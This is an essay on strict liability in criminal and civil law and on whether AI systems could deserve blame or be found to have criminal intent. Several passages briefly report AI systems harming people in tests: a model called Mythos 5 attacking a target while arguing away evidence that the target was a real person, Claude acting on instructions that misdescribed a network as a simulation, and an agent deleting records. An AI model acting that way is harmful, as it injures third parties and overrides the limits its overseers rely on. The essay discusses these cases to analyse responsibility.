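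According to the U.S. Supreme Court's history in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), an English court held in 1814 that nobody could be guilty of selling impure food without knowing it was impure. But in 1846 another court penalised a dealer for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had no reason to suspect that it was adulterated. Baron Parke, one of the judges, accepted that an innocent man might suffer, but thought the public would suffer more if officials had to prove knowledge in every case, because they would very seldom succeed.

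Industrialization strengthened the argument for holding people liable without a guilty mind. A dairy that supplies a whole city can make thousands of people ill with one bad batch, and its customers can't test the milk before they drink it.

### Drug sellers and company presidents

In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the government charged the defendants with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form, an offence that carried up to five years in prison. They objected that the charge didn't accuse them of knowing what the drugs were, and the trial court dismissed it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had chosen to protect the buyers. Anyone who dealt in drugs had to find out "at his peril" whether the law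 covered what they sold.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an individual inside a company. Dotterweich was president and general manager of a firm that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Some shipments were mislabelled or adulterated. The jury couldn't agree about the company but found Dotterweich guilty. The Court upheld his conviction, although Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had shown that Dotterweich even knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that the law could place the risk on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", since Dotterweich, unlike the customers, at least had a chance to find out about the goods. The law also protected dealers from conviction if they had a signed guarantee from the supplier.

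In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this liability could extend to the president of a large company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 inspectors wrote to him about rats and mice in the Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 they found similar conditions in Baltimore, and some of the food there was still contaminated when they returned in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but the jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

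The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the problem or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It didn't have to prove that he knew about the mice in Baltimore. The majority added that an executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless, because the law doesn't require the impossible. Justice Potter Stewart recognised this as the language of negligence and agreed with it, but he dissented because the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if they thought him responsible.

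### A scrap collector and a rifle owner

Morissette's own case shows the limit the Supreme Court set on liability without a guilty mind. In 1948 he went hunting on an Air Force practice range in Michigan and failed to get a deer. To cover his expenses, he took three tons of rusting bomb casings that had lain in heaps, some for years. He flattened them with a tractor and sold them for $84, all in broad daylight. He told investigators he thought the government had abandoned them. The trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that belief, and sentenced him to two months in prison or a $200 fine.

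The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Theft is an old crime that carries heavy penalties and lasting disgrace, and courts had always required a guilty mind for it. Justice Robert Jackson contrasted it with what he called public welfare offences, such as selling adulterated food. The penalties for these are usually small, a conviction does little damage to the defendant's reputation, and the defendant could usually have prevented the violation with reasonable care. Jackson did not try to draw a precise line between the two groups.

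In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant had a rifle of a type that normally fires one shot per trigger pull. Someone had altered it to fire continuously, which made it a machine gun that the law required him to register. Staples testified that it had never fired that way while he had it. The trial judge told the jury that, to convict, it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a kind likely to be regulated. He received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine, though the maximum was ten years in prison.

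The Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove the rifle's owner knew what it could do. About half of American homes contained a gun, so an ordinary person would not think to check for special rules just because they owned one. Without that requirement of proof, someone who inherited a rifle and left it in the attic could go to prison because of a part they had never seen. The Court distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades, whose owner would hardly be surprised to learn that the law restricted them.

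*Staples* also reinterpreted *Balint* as requiring the prosecution to prove that the sellers knew they were selling drugs, but not that they knew the drugs were narcotics covered by the law. Similarly, someone who honestly believed they were shipping distilled water would be innocent of shipping acid without the proper papers. Obvious danger therefore partly substitutes for a guilty mind, because it gives a person a reason to investigate. This reasoning only applies to a defendant who can recognise a danger and respond to it.

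### A farmhouse and a building site

British courts have had similar trouble deciding which offences are strict. The defendant in the House of Lords case *Sweet v Parsley* (1969) was Stephanie Sweet, a teacher who rented a farmhouse in Oxfordshire and let out rooms, keeping one for herself and visiting occasionally to collect the rent. In June 1967 the police searched the house while she was away and found cannabis. Magistrates fined her £25 for being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking it, although the prosecution accepted that she hadn't known about the smoking.

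The prosecution's lawyer argued that the law had to be strict enough to catch careless landlords, and that a court could always release an innocent one without punishment. Sweet's lawyer replied that headmasters and prison governors would then have no defence either. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that courts must presume that an offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament intended otherwise. *Mens Rea essential element of statutory Offence*, a summary of the case, reproduces a passage saying that before a court abandons that presumption, it should ask whether the public interest really requires stopping an innocent person from proving her innocence so that fewer guilty people escape.

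The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, applied strict liability to building safety in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984). A contractor, a project manager and a site agent were on trial for departing substantially from approved plans in a way likely to cause injury or damage. LawTeacher's *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney-General* (2019) reports that the magistrate acquitted them because the prosecution had not proved they knew the change was material. The Privy Council held that the prosecution didn't have to prove this, even though the offence carried up to three years in prison. Lord Scarman explained that the presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind can be displaced only for matters of social concern, such as public safety, and only if strict liability serves the law's purpose by making people more vigilant.

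### Canada's middle category

The Supreme Court of Canada found a compromise in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city, in Ontario, had hired a company to dispose of its waste. The company covered some freshwater springs beside a creek and piled garbage on top, to within twenty feet of the water, and the creek became polluted. A court convicted the company, and prosecutors charged the city as well. Four lower courts in turn acquitted the city, convicted it, quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

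Justice Brian Dickson, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, divided offences into three groups.

| Type of offence | What the prosecution must prove | What the defendant can prove to avoid conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Full mens rea | The act and a guilty mind | Nothing, since a reasonable doubt is enough |
| Strict liability | The act | That it probably took reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake about the facts |
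| Absolute liability | The act | Lack of fault is no defence |

Public welfare offences belong in the middle row unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. The city therefore got a new trial, where it could try to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Strantz's *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* traces how Canadian courts, legislatures and industry took up this defence, known as *due diligence*. Requiring the defendant to prove reasonable care addresses Baron Parke's worry about proof, because a company knows far more than a prosecutor about its precautions.

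The names for these kinds of liability vary between countries. *Hin Lin Yee and Another v. HKSAR* (2010), from the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal, notes that some lawyers use "strict" loosely for offences that allow no defence at all.

LawNow quotes Dickson's main practical argument against absolute liability, that there was no evidence it made people more careful. Someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if his care won't count in his favour.

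### Wootton's proposal

The judges in these cases treated strict liability as an exception that needs a special reason. Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist who sat as a magistrate for decades, thought that it should be the rule. Her argument in *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963) was roughly this:

1. Criminal courts exist mainly to prevent harmful acts, not to punish wickedness.
2. An act does the same harm whether a person did it deliberately, carelessly or by accident.
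3. A court should therefore decide guilt by asking only whether the person did the forbidden act.
4. The person's state of mind matters afterwards, when the court chooses what is most likely to prevent another such act.

Under this scheme, a court would convict all five couriers who delivered the poisoned chocolates, including the one whom nobody had warned, but would then treat them differently. It might detain the courier who wanted the woman dead. The one who ignored the warnings might be banned from the job. The court could send the unwarned courier home, since he is no more dangerous than anyone else.

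Wootton also doubted that courts could measure how much a person was to blame, because nobody can tell whether another person couldn't resist an impulse or simply didn't. The psychiatrists in *R v Keal*, for example, were evenly divided. Wootton thought the distinction between prison and hospital should fade, so that courts could choose whatever seemed likely to work.

### Hart's reply

H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, accepted that preventing crime is a good reason to have a system of punishment. But in essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), he argued that fairness separately requires the state to punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do otherwise. The unwarned courier had no such opportunity, because nothing about the parcel gave him a reason to refuse it.

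Hart also thought that excuses protect people's freedom to plan their lives. Under a system that allows excuses, someone who chooses to obey the law can be fairly confident that the state will leave her alone. Under Wootton's system, a woman who slips on ice and knocks over a passer-by has done the outward part of an assault. The police would have a reason to investigate her, and experts would decide what to do with her by predicting her future behaviour. The case of Jones, who tried to steal a jacket, suggests that such predictions can keep someone confined for a long time.

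Attempted crimes cause a further problem for Wootton. A man who fires a gun and misses his neighbour may have done no harm. The court has to know what he was trying to do before it can decide whether he attempted murder or fired by accident, so it can't leave his state of mind until after the verdict.

Finally, Hart pointed out that people constantly interpret one another's movements as signs of intention, and that a law which ignored intention would conflict with ordinary life. The *Morissette* opinion quotes a remark by Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier Supreme Court justice, that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

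Hart admitted that some people may commit crimes because they hope to fake an excuse, and that a law without excuses might deter them. He thought fairness justified allowing excuses anyway.

Hart's argument about punishment is stronger than Wootton's, but hers is still a sensible way to decide who or what is dangerous enough to need restraining. Hart's objection to it rests on people's interest in running their own lives. A lift has no such interest, so engineers who take a faulty one out of service don't have to ask whether it could have done otherwise.

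The Canadian defence of due diligence meets Hart's condition fairly well, and so does the defence of powerlessness in *Park*. *Balint* is harder to reconcile with that condition, because a careful pharmacist whose supplier had skilfully mislabelled a bottle could still be guilty. A defender of the rule might say that the pharmacist could have avoided the risk by choosing another trade. That is a harsh answer to someone facing five years in prison, but a more reasonable one to someone who only has to pay for damage.

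### Wild animals and dangerous activities

Civil courts impose liability without fault more readily than criminal courts, because their main aim is to compensate the victim. In Morissette, the Supreme Court overturned the defendant's theft conviction but noted that, regardless of his good intentions, he could still have had to pay for the casings if the government hadn't in fact abandoned them.

The keeper of a tiger must likewise pay for the injuries it causes, even if he built a sound cage and checked it every night. The law presumes that everyone knows tigers are dangerous. The keeper of a dog was traditionally strictly liable only if he knew that particular dog was dangerous, though many legislatures have since changed that rule.

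The animal's state of mind doesn't matter either. In the English case *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, which went after it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The elephant was tame and had no wish to hurt her, but Mr Justice Devlin held the circus liable. He said that if a man had a heart attack on finding an escaped tiger on his bed, the tiger's friendly intentions would be no defence.

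A similar rule applies to some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. Roughly, these are uncommon activities that remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care.

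English judges have been reluctant to extend the rule. In a later case about solvents that had seeped from a tannery into a water company's borehole, the House of Lords held that the defendant was liable only if it could have foreseen that kind of harm. Estates Gazette reports that the Lords thought Parliament, not the courts, should generally decide whether to impose strict liability on high-risk operations.

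### How strict liability changes what people do

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why the choice of rule can matter even for people who are always careful. Suppose a builder could earn £7,000 from a job that involves blasting. Without precautions, the blasting has a 2.4 per cent chance of doing £500,000 of damage to the neighbours' houses. Precautions costing £4,000 would cut that chance to 1 per cent.

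Expected harm without precautions: 2.4 per cent × £500,000 = £12,000

Expected harm with precautions: 1 per cent × £500,000 = £5,000

The precautions cost £4,000 and reduce expected harm by £7,000, so a court would probably find the builder negligent if he skipped them. If he takes them, his costs depend on which liability rule applies.

Under negligence: £4,000 for precautions + £0 in damages = £4,000, so he gains £3,000 and goes ahead

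Under strict liability: £4,000 for precautions + £5,000 in expected damages = £9,000, so he would lose £2,000 and turns the job down

The builder would take the same precautions under either rule. Under negligence, he ignores the remaining £5,000 of expected harm because the neighbours bear it, so he does a job whose total cost to everyone exceeds its value to him. Strict liability makes him count that harm. Even if Dickson is right that liability without fault doesn't make careful people more careful, it could still prevent harm by discouraging the activity itself.

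If the job were worth £10,000 to the builder, he would do it under both rules, and strict liability would only move the cost from the neighbours to him. Strict liability can also discourage work that is worth doing. If the job were worth £7,000 to the builder and the blasting would open a road worth another £5,000 to the town, the total benefit of £12,000 would justify the job, but the builder would still refuse it unless the town paid him more. Neighbours who expect full compensation also have less reason to protect their own property.

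The calculation also assumes that the builder can pay. Suppose his company has only £100,000 and goes bankrupt if the claims are larger.

Cost to the company with precautions: £4,000 + 1 per cent × £100,000 = £5,000

Cost to the company without precautions: 2.4 per cent × £100,000 = £2,400

The company now does best by blasting without precautions. The neighbours face £12,000 of expected harm and will recover only a fifth of it on average. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring insurance, as many do for drivers.

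### The keeper and the tiger

Strict liability only reduces what a prosecutor or a victim has to prove about a defendant. The defendant must still be able to obey the law, pay, or suffer a penalty, so the fact that courts can convict people without proof of a guilty mind does not mean they could convict a machine. Park could have changed Acme's cleaning system after the first letter, and Acme and the city of Sault Ste. Marie could pay fines because the law treats them as persons with money of their own. An AI agent that deletes a company's records has no money and is not a legal person, so a judgment against it would give the company nothing.

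A tiger can't obey a statute or pay damages, so the law holds its keeper liable for a mauling, even if he did nothing wrong. This doesn't make the tiger blameworthy, but it gives the keeper a reason to build a stronger cage.

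## Can a system without understanding deserve blame?

Nobody blames a tiger for mauling someone, even if it attacked on purpose, but a person who did the same would deserve a great deal of blame. Philosophers disagree about what the person has that the tiger lacks, and therefore about whether an AI system could ever have it.

### Control, knowledge and reasons

Most accounts of moral responsibility include three conditions. A person must have control over what she does, so a bus passenger who falls on someone when the driver brakes isn't to blame for that person's bruises. She must know what she is doing, or at least be in a position to find out. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because someone switched the labels fails this condition. She must also be able to respond to moral reasons. A toddler who bites his sister may have control over what he does and know that he is biting her, but he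 can't yet understand why he shouldn't.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this last condition in 1998. The blog essay *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes the two abilities it combines. Someone is *receptive* to reasons if she can recognise that certain facts count for or against an action, and *reactive* if she can normally adjust her behaviour to fit. A woman with a compulsion to check her front door is receptive but not reactive if she sees that she is making a friend miss a train but cannot stop.

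Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, than reactivity, the ability to act on them. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and some of them must be moral reasons. But she needs to be only weakly reactive. If a thief would stop for even one good reason, he is able to stop, and his failure to stop for other good reasons counts against him.

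### Excuses and exemptions

*Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P.F. Strawson (1962), changed how philosophers think about blame. Strawson began with how much people care about one another's attitudes. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us, and they rest on a demand that others treat us with some regard. When someone wrongs a third person we feel indignation, and when we do wrong ourselves we feel guilt.

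Two kinds of plea can change these reactions. An excuse, such as "He didn't realise" or "He was pushed", gives us reason to see the injury differently. We still expect good will from the man, and it turns out that he didn't lack it. The courier's mistake is an excuse of this kind. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", gives us reason to see the person differently, as someone to whom our ordinary demands don't fully apply. The five-year-old is exempt in this way because of his age.

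When we exempt someone, we tend to adopt what Strawson called the *objective attitude*. We think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. This attitude leaves room for fear and pity, but not for resentment. We may talk to him and even negotiate with him, but we "cannot reason with him", only pretend to. We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults for a while, for instance to get relief from a difficult relative, though Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up with everybody.

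Calling a machine "less blameworthy" wrongly implies that it can be blamed at all. A confused nurse who gives a patient too much of a drug deserves less blame than a malicious one, but she still owes the patient an explanation and probably an apology, and her colleagues will expect more care from her afterwards. An automatic pump that makes the same error has no obligations to anyone, so blame doesn't apply to it.

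An excuse also makes sense only for someone who could have been to blame. In four of the incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions wrongly described a network as a simulation. A human tester given the same instructions would have a good excuse. If Claude can't be blamed, the instructions explain what happened and help engineers prevent a repeat, but they don't excuse Claude. So a company can't consistently call its model a mere tool and also say that it deserves forgiveness for an honest mistake.

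The border between the two isn't sharp. Strawson admitted to dealing in "crude dichotomies", and parents hold a ten-year-old responsible for some things and not for others. An AI system might one day be in a similar position, and then "less blameworthy" could describe it accurately. Whether that could happen depends on what makes something a candidate for blame.

### Moral zombies

One view is that a system must be able to feel before it can deserve blame. Véliz (2021), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Moral zombies* that the zombies of philosophy could not be moral agents. They would give to charity, keep promises and betray their friends, but without ever feeling pain, pleasure, guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some of their work, such as choosing between job applicants, and argues that algorithms could not be moral agents either.

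Véliz argues that a moral agent acts for moral reasons, and that a fact can be a reason for someone only if it matters to them. Nothing matters to a thing that can't feel, she argues, because "entities that do not feel cannot value". A robot that offers to carry a stranger's shopping is following an instruction, not responding to the ache in the stranger's arms, because it has no idea what an ache is like. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of suffering, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks moral understanding needs some experience of pain and pleasure, so a system that lacks conscious understanding lacks moral understanding too.

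Véliz supports this with an example about rules. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry, but it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but would soon need another. Someone who understands what is bad about suffering doesn't need a list of exceptions.

This objection applies better to the hand-written rules of older software than to language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples and can explain why a vaccination is worth a few tears. But the tests of Mythos 5 lend some support to her distinction between a reason and an instruction. An explicit order not to attack usually stopped the model, whereas facts showing that its target was a real person did not. This result comes from one model in one kind of exercise, and several other models held back and gave the harm as their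 reason.

Véliz also warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. That is a reason to be careful about how we describe algorithms, but it isn't evidence about whether they are moral agents. Blaming one party also doesn't automatically clear another. If a gang leader sends a gunman to kill someone, both can be fully to blame.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that officials are accountable only if they respond to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer. An official dislikes losing rank and would hate to spend part of a short life in prison. This argument would apply even to an official with no moral understanding, provided that she feared the penalty.

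### Evil without a mind

Floridi argued in 2016 that people have nothing to fear from machines without a mental life, but he had earlier argued that such machines can do evil. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and morally evil if any action crosses it.

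A pump might monitor a patient, adjust her medicine and learn from the results. If the threshold is 10 milligrams an hour and the pump once delivers 14, it is evil in this sense, regardless of what it believed or felt.

According to Véliz, Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act. To be *responsible*, it also needs the right intentional states (roughly, beliefs and aims). So their theory allows a drug pump to be a moral agent and accountable for an overdose without being responsible for it. This distinction is useful to a hospital, which can find the source of the harm and correct or remove it without first settling whether the pump has a mind. The theory also covers animals and organisations.

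Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as a fit target for praise or blame. Most people do use the words that way, and "evil" is an odd description of a pump with a worn sensor. Vocabulary aside, however, the two sides agree that the pump caused the harm, that someone should stop it from doing so again, and that it doesn't deserve blame. "Accountable" here means little more than being an adaptable cause of harm, so evidence that a machine is accountable in this sense isn't evidence that it is culpable.

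### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025) makes a bolder claim in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, because she keeps the demanding conditions and argues that a system could meet them without experiencing anything. She imagines a team that can give a robot every ability except consciousness. If the robot could act intentionally, use moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, she thinks it would be a moral agent and could be responsible for what it did.

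Intentional action needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but these often don't feel like anything. Someone may believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for the trip, without any experience of believing it. Moral concepts are a harder case, because pain is surely one of them and we feel pain. Semler replies that we also have a concept of pain from the outside, which we use whenever someone else is hurt. A robot could know that people want pain to stop, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is usually wrong, and lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.

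She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose a man can drive home by a short route, where he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, where he would injure nobody. He must be able to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and change his route because of it. This last ability, *regulative control*, also means that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. None of the three obviously requires feelings, although feelings often help people exercise them.

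Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding as a set of abilities. One example is the claim that it is wrong to read a friend's diary because the friend hasn't agreed to it. Someone who understands this can follow the explanation when another person gives it and put it in her own words. If she knows only that the friend hasn't agreed, she can work out that reading the diary is wrong. If she knows only that it is wrong, she can supply the reason. She can also draw the conclusion and supply the reason in a similar case, such as reading the friend's text messages.

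In theory, today's models can do much of this. But Mythos 5 lacked regulative control when it did not change its behavior in response to new facts about the maintainer. It therefore fell short of Semler's standard in that case, whether or not it was conscious.

Semler's best reply to Véliz is that a little experience adds little to anyone's understanding. A person who has only felt ordinary sadness doesn't thereby understand severe depression, and someone with depression might reasonably object if she claimed to. We also can't imagine what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet we can understand why it would be wrong to hurt one. If our own experience helps so little in these cases, it is unclear why having a small amount of it should be decisive.

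But everyone in her examples has felt something. A being that had never felt anything might know that pain is bad only as a card player knows that hearts are trumps. It could apply the rule perfectly without seeing why anyone should care. Semler admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She also accepts that it won't convince people who base responsibility on emotion, as Strawson did. She claims at least to have shifted the burden of proof, and that seems right, since it isn't enough to say that machines feel nothing.

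Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar conclusion from political philosophy. John Rawls held that a person, for political purposes, is someone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what makes life good. *Artificial Persons* argues that neither capacity requires feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current AI systems have these capacities, and they expect future systems to acquire them only if developers deliberately design them to. One obstacle is that both capacities require someone who persists over time, whereas a running copy of a model may exist for only a few minutes. This matters for blame too, because a copy that has stopped running can't feel guilty or make amends for what it did.

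### Free will is not enough

The philosopher List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we can't conclude a machine is blameless just because it only does what its program makes it do. List says that something has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does through those goals and beliefs.

His test for control is whether a goal makes the difference to an action. Suppose an agent deletes a folder to free up disk space. The goal controls the action, in his sense, if the agent would have left the folder alone without that goal and would delete it in similar situations with that goal. A researcher could check both conditions by changing the agent's goal and running it again.

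It is harder to see how the agent could have alternatives, since its program may be deterministic. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The description "an agent deciding whether to delete a folder" fits a huge number of exact states of the machine. Some lead to deletion and others don't, so both options are open at the level of decisions. The same is true of people if physics fixes everything in their brains. A critic could object that both options are open only because the description leaves out so much detail, and that a coin in the air has two options in the same sense. But List doesn't attribute choices to coins, because we can explain how they land without mentioning goals. He excludes thermostats and simple chess programs for the same reason, since we can explain their behaviour just as well by treating them as mechanisms.

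Free will in this sense doesn't require consciousness, and it isn't enough for moral responsibility. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought, so we don't hold them morally responsible. An AI system could likewise meet the conditions of control and knowledge and still be exempt from responsibility because it couldn't respond to moral reasons.

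### Should we blame psychopaths?

An ape is an easy case because it fails to grasp so much else, but psychopaths are harder. They are conscious, they usually know what they are doing, and some are highly intelligent. They can say what other people consider wrong, but they show little sign of guilt, shame or sympathy. Suppose a psychopath tricks a widow out of her savings. He knows that this is illegal and that she will suffer, but he doesn't see her suffering as a reason not to do it.

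The philosopher Neil Levy thinks psychopaths don't deserve full blame. Véliz reports his earlier argument that they can't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being that way. In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), Levy goes further and supposes that a psychopath does know what morality requires. He argues that a psychopath who doesn't properly appreciate what it means to cause another person distress still does something less grave than a normal person who breaks the same rule. To a psychopath who swindles widows, the rule against it may be much like a rule against parking on a yellow line. Some jurisdictions make a similar distinction in insanity law, asking whether a defendant appreciated that his act was wrong and not merely whether he knew it.

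Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, takes the other side of this debate, which is about whether blame requires moral competence. He defines this as the ability to respond to moral considerations. Opponents of this requirement point out that psychopaths act deliberately and on their own judgements about what they have reason to do. The swindler has judged that the widow's loss doesn't count. That judgement expresses contempt for her, and she has good grounds to resent it. Even if he is incapable of seeing her loss any other way, he still holds her in contempt.

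The two sides may mean different things by blame. If blame is a kind of penalty, it seems unfair to impose it on someone who never had a chance to see what was wrong, as Hart argued about punishment. If it is a kind of protest, the victim can reasonably protest at what the man thinks of her. Semler adds that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality and ignore it. Even if they aren't moral agents, the cause may be poor self-control and planning rather than missing emotions. So psychopaths don't prove that feeling is necessary for responsibility, though Véliz's use of them might suggest they do.

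Levy's argument applies even more strongly to a language model if the model feels nothing. All its information about distress would then come from its training data, not from having been hurt or having felt sorry for someone who was.

It is less clear that an AI system could show the contempt that Talbert's side relies on. An agent might well list the harm to a stranger, give it no weight and carry on, which looks like a judgement that the stranger doesn't count. But the swindler's contempt is offensive partly because he puts his own interests above the widow's. If nothing matters to a system, it has no interests to put above anyone's. Mythos 5 didn't reason contemptuously either. It kept finding arguments that the maintainer wasn't real, which it wouldn't have needed if real people counted for nothing to it.

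### What would count as evidence?

Because these philosophers want different things from a candidate for blame, they would look for different evidence.

| View | What responsibility or blame requires | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Véliz | Moral understanding based on some experience of pain and pleasure | Signs of sentience that go beyond behaviour |
| Floridi and Sanders | The right intentional states, though mindless agents can be accountable | Whether the system has beliefs and aims of the right kind |
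| Semler | Moral understanding, which needs no experience | Whether it can explain a wrong, recognise new cases and change its conduct |
| List | Free will and a capacity for moral thought | Whether its goals and moral judgements explain its actions |
| Levy | A proper appreciation of what it means to cause distress | How it acquired its moral knowledge |
| Talbert | Judgements about reasons, perhaps without moral competence | Whether it acts on a judgement that its victims don't count |

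Since models learn to reproduce human talk, an AI system's apology is weak evidence on almost any of these views. Its conduct is more informative, provided that researchers vary the right things. They could give an agent many tasks with a tempting shortcut, and arrange that the shortcut hurts a stranger in half of them and is harmless in the rest. Suppose that two agents produce these results:

Agent A: takes 90 per cent of harmless shortcuts and 20 per cent of harmful ones, a difference of 70 points

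Agent B: takes 3 per cent of harmless shortcuts and 3 per cent of harmful ones, a difference of 0 points

Agent B is much less dangerous here because it takes far fewer harmful shortcuts. But nothing in its results suggests that it avoids them because of the harm. It may just avoid shortcuts in general. Agent A hurts more people, yet it is the better candidate for responsibility because it usually changes course when someone would get hurt. GPT-5.5 was a little like agent B in the simulated attacks, where it mostly held back because it saw no workable way to proceed.

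Even agent A might only be following a rule from its training. To find out, the researchers would have to test it on kinds of harm that its training didn't cover, and make sure that it couldn't detect the test. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard for a system to have its own ethics. The system must work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. Lu compares Deep Blue, which relied on human-designed formulas for judging chess positions, with AlphaGo, a program whose successors taught themselves the board game Go and found moves that professionals later studied. Lu thinks that current language models are still like Deep Blue in ethics, because their principles come from their developers.

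A system's ability to criticise and revise its principles is a better sign of responsibility than where those principles came from. Most people get theirs from their parents, so origin can't be the whole test. Researchers could look for this ability without knowing whether the system is conscious, though Lu leaves open whether full responsibility also requires consciousness.

A moral zombie would pass all these tests, because by definition it behaves exactly as a responsible person does. If an AI system passed them too, Semler would have reason to hold it responsible. Véliz would still exempt it unless there were also good evidence that it could feel.

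## Could a court find intent in an AI system, or punish one?

A company feels nothing, so on Véliz's view it could not be a moral agent, but American courts have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1909 in a case against a railway. A defendant therefore doesn't need experiences of its own to be found guilty. Whether the same legal methods could work for an AI system depends on where a company's guilty mind comes from.

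### How a company gets a guilty mind

A company's intent usually comes from an employee. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) explains that a court can treat an employee's state of mind as the company's own if she was doing her job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". If a sales manager bribes an official to win a contract, a court can find that the company intended the bribe. The Model Penal Code limits the rule to the states of mind of the company's senior officials.

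The rule doesn't help a prosecutor when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the law required banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. A federal appeals court approved this method, which lawyers call the *collective knowledge doctrine*.

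The doctrine works better for attributing knowledge to a company than for attributing purpose. If one engineer knows that a valve leaks and another knows that a hospital uses it, their company has both facts and could have put them together. But if two employees each want something lawful, combining their aims doesn't give the company a criminal purpose. Abbott and Sarch describe the doctrine as a justified pretence, in which the court acts as if the company knew a fact because the company wrongly kept itself from learning it.

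Both methods rely on people's intentions. A company always has people whose intentions a court can use because, unlike an AI system, it consists of people. If a developer built an AI system to steal, a court could attribute her intention to the system, but it could more easily convict her. If nobody intended any harm, the court would have no intention to attribute to the system.

In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini divides the scholars in this debate into "expansionists" and "moderates". Giannini notes elsewhere that many of them rely on the comparison with companies. However, a fine on a company ultimately affects the people behind it.

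### Intent as a tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious. American statutes also let software make binding contracts without human review, and the intent comes from the decision to use the software. Searle thought that any meaning in a computer's states came from its designers. Gervais and Nay reply that this hardly matters in law, which has never required intent to be original rather than derived from someone else.

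That is convincing for contracts, where the other side has to rely on what it can see, but less so for crime. Juries also infer a defendant's intention from his conduct, but the conduct is only evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. Morissette took the bomb casings deliberately, for example, but his belief that the government had abandoned them still mattered. Gervais and Nay accept that crime is a harder problem. They reject attributing criminal intent to an AI system itself, because nobody can blame or punish it in a morally meaningful way.

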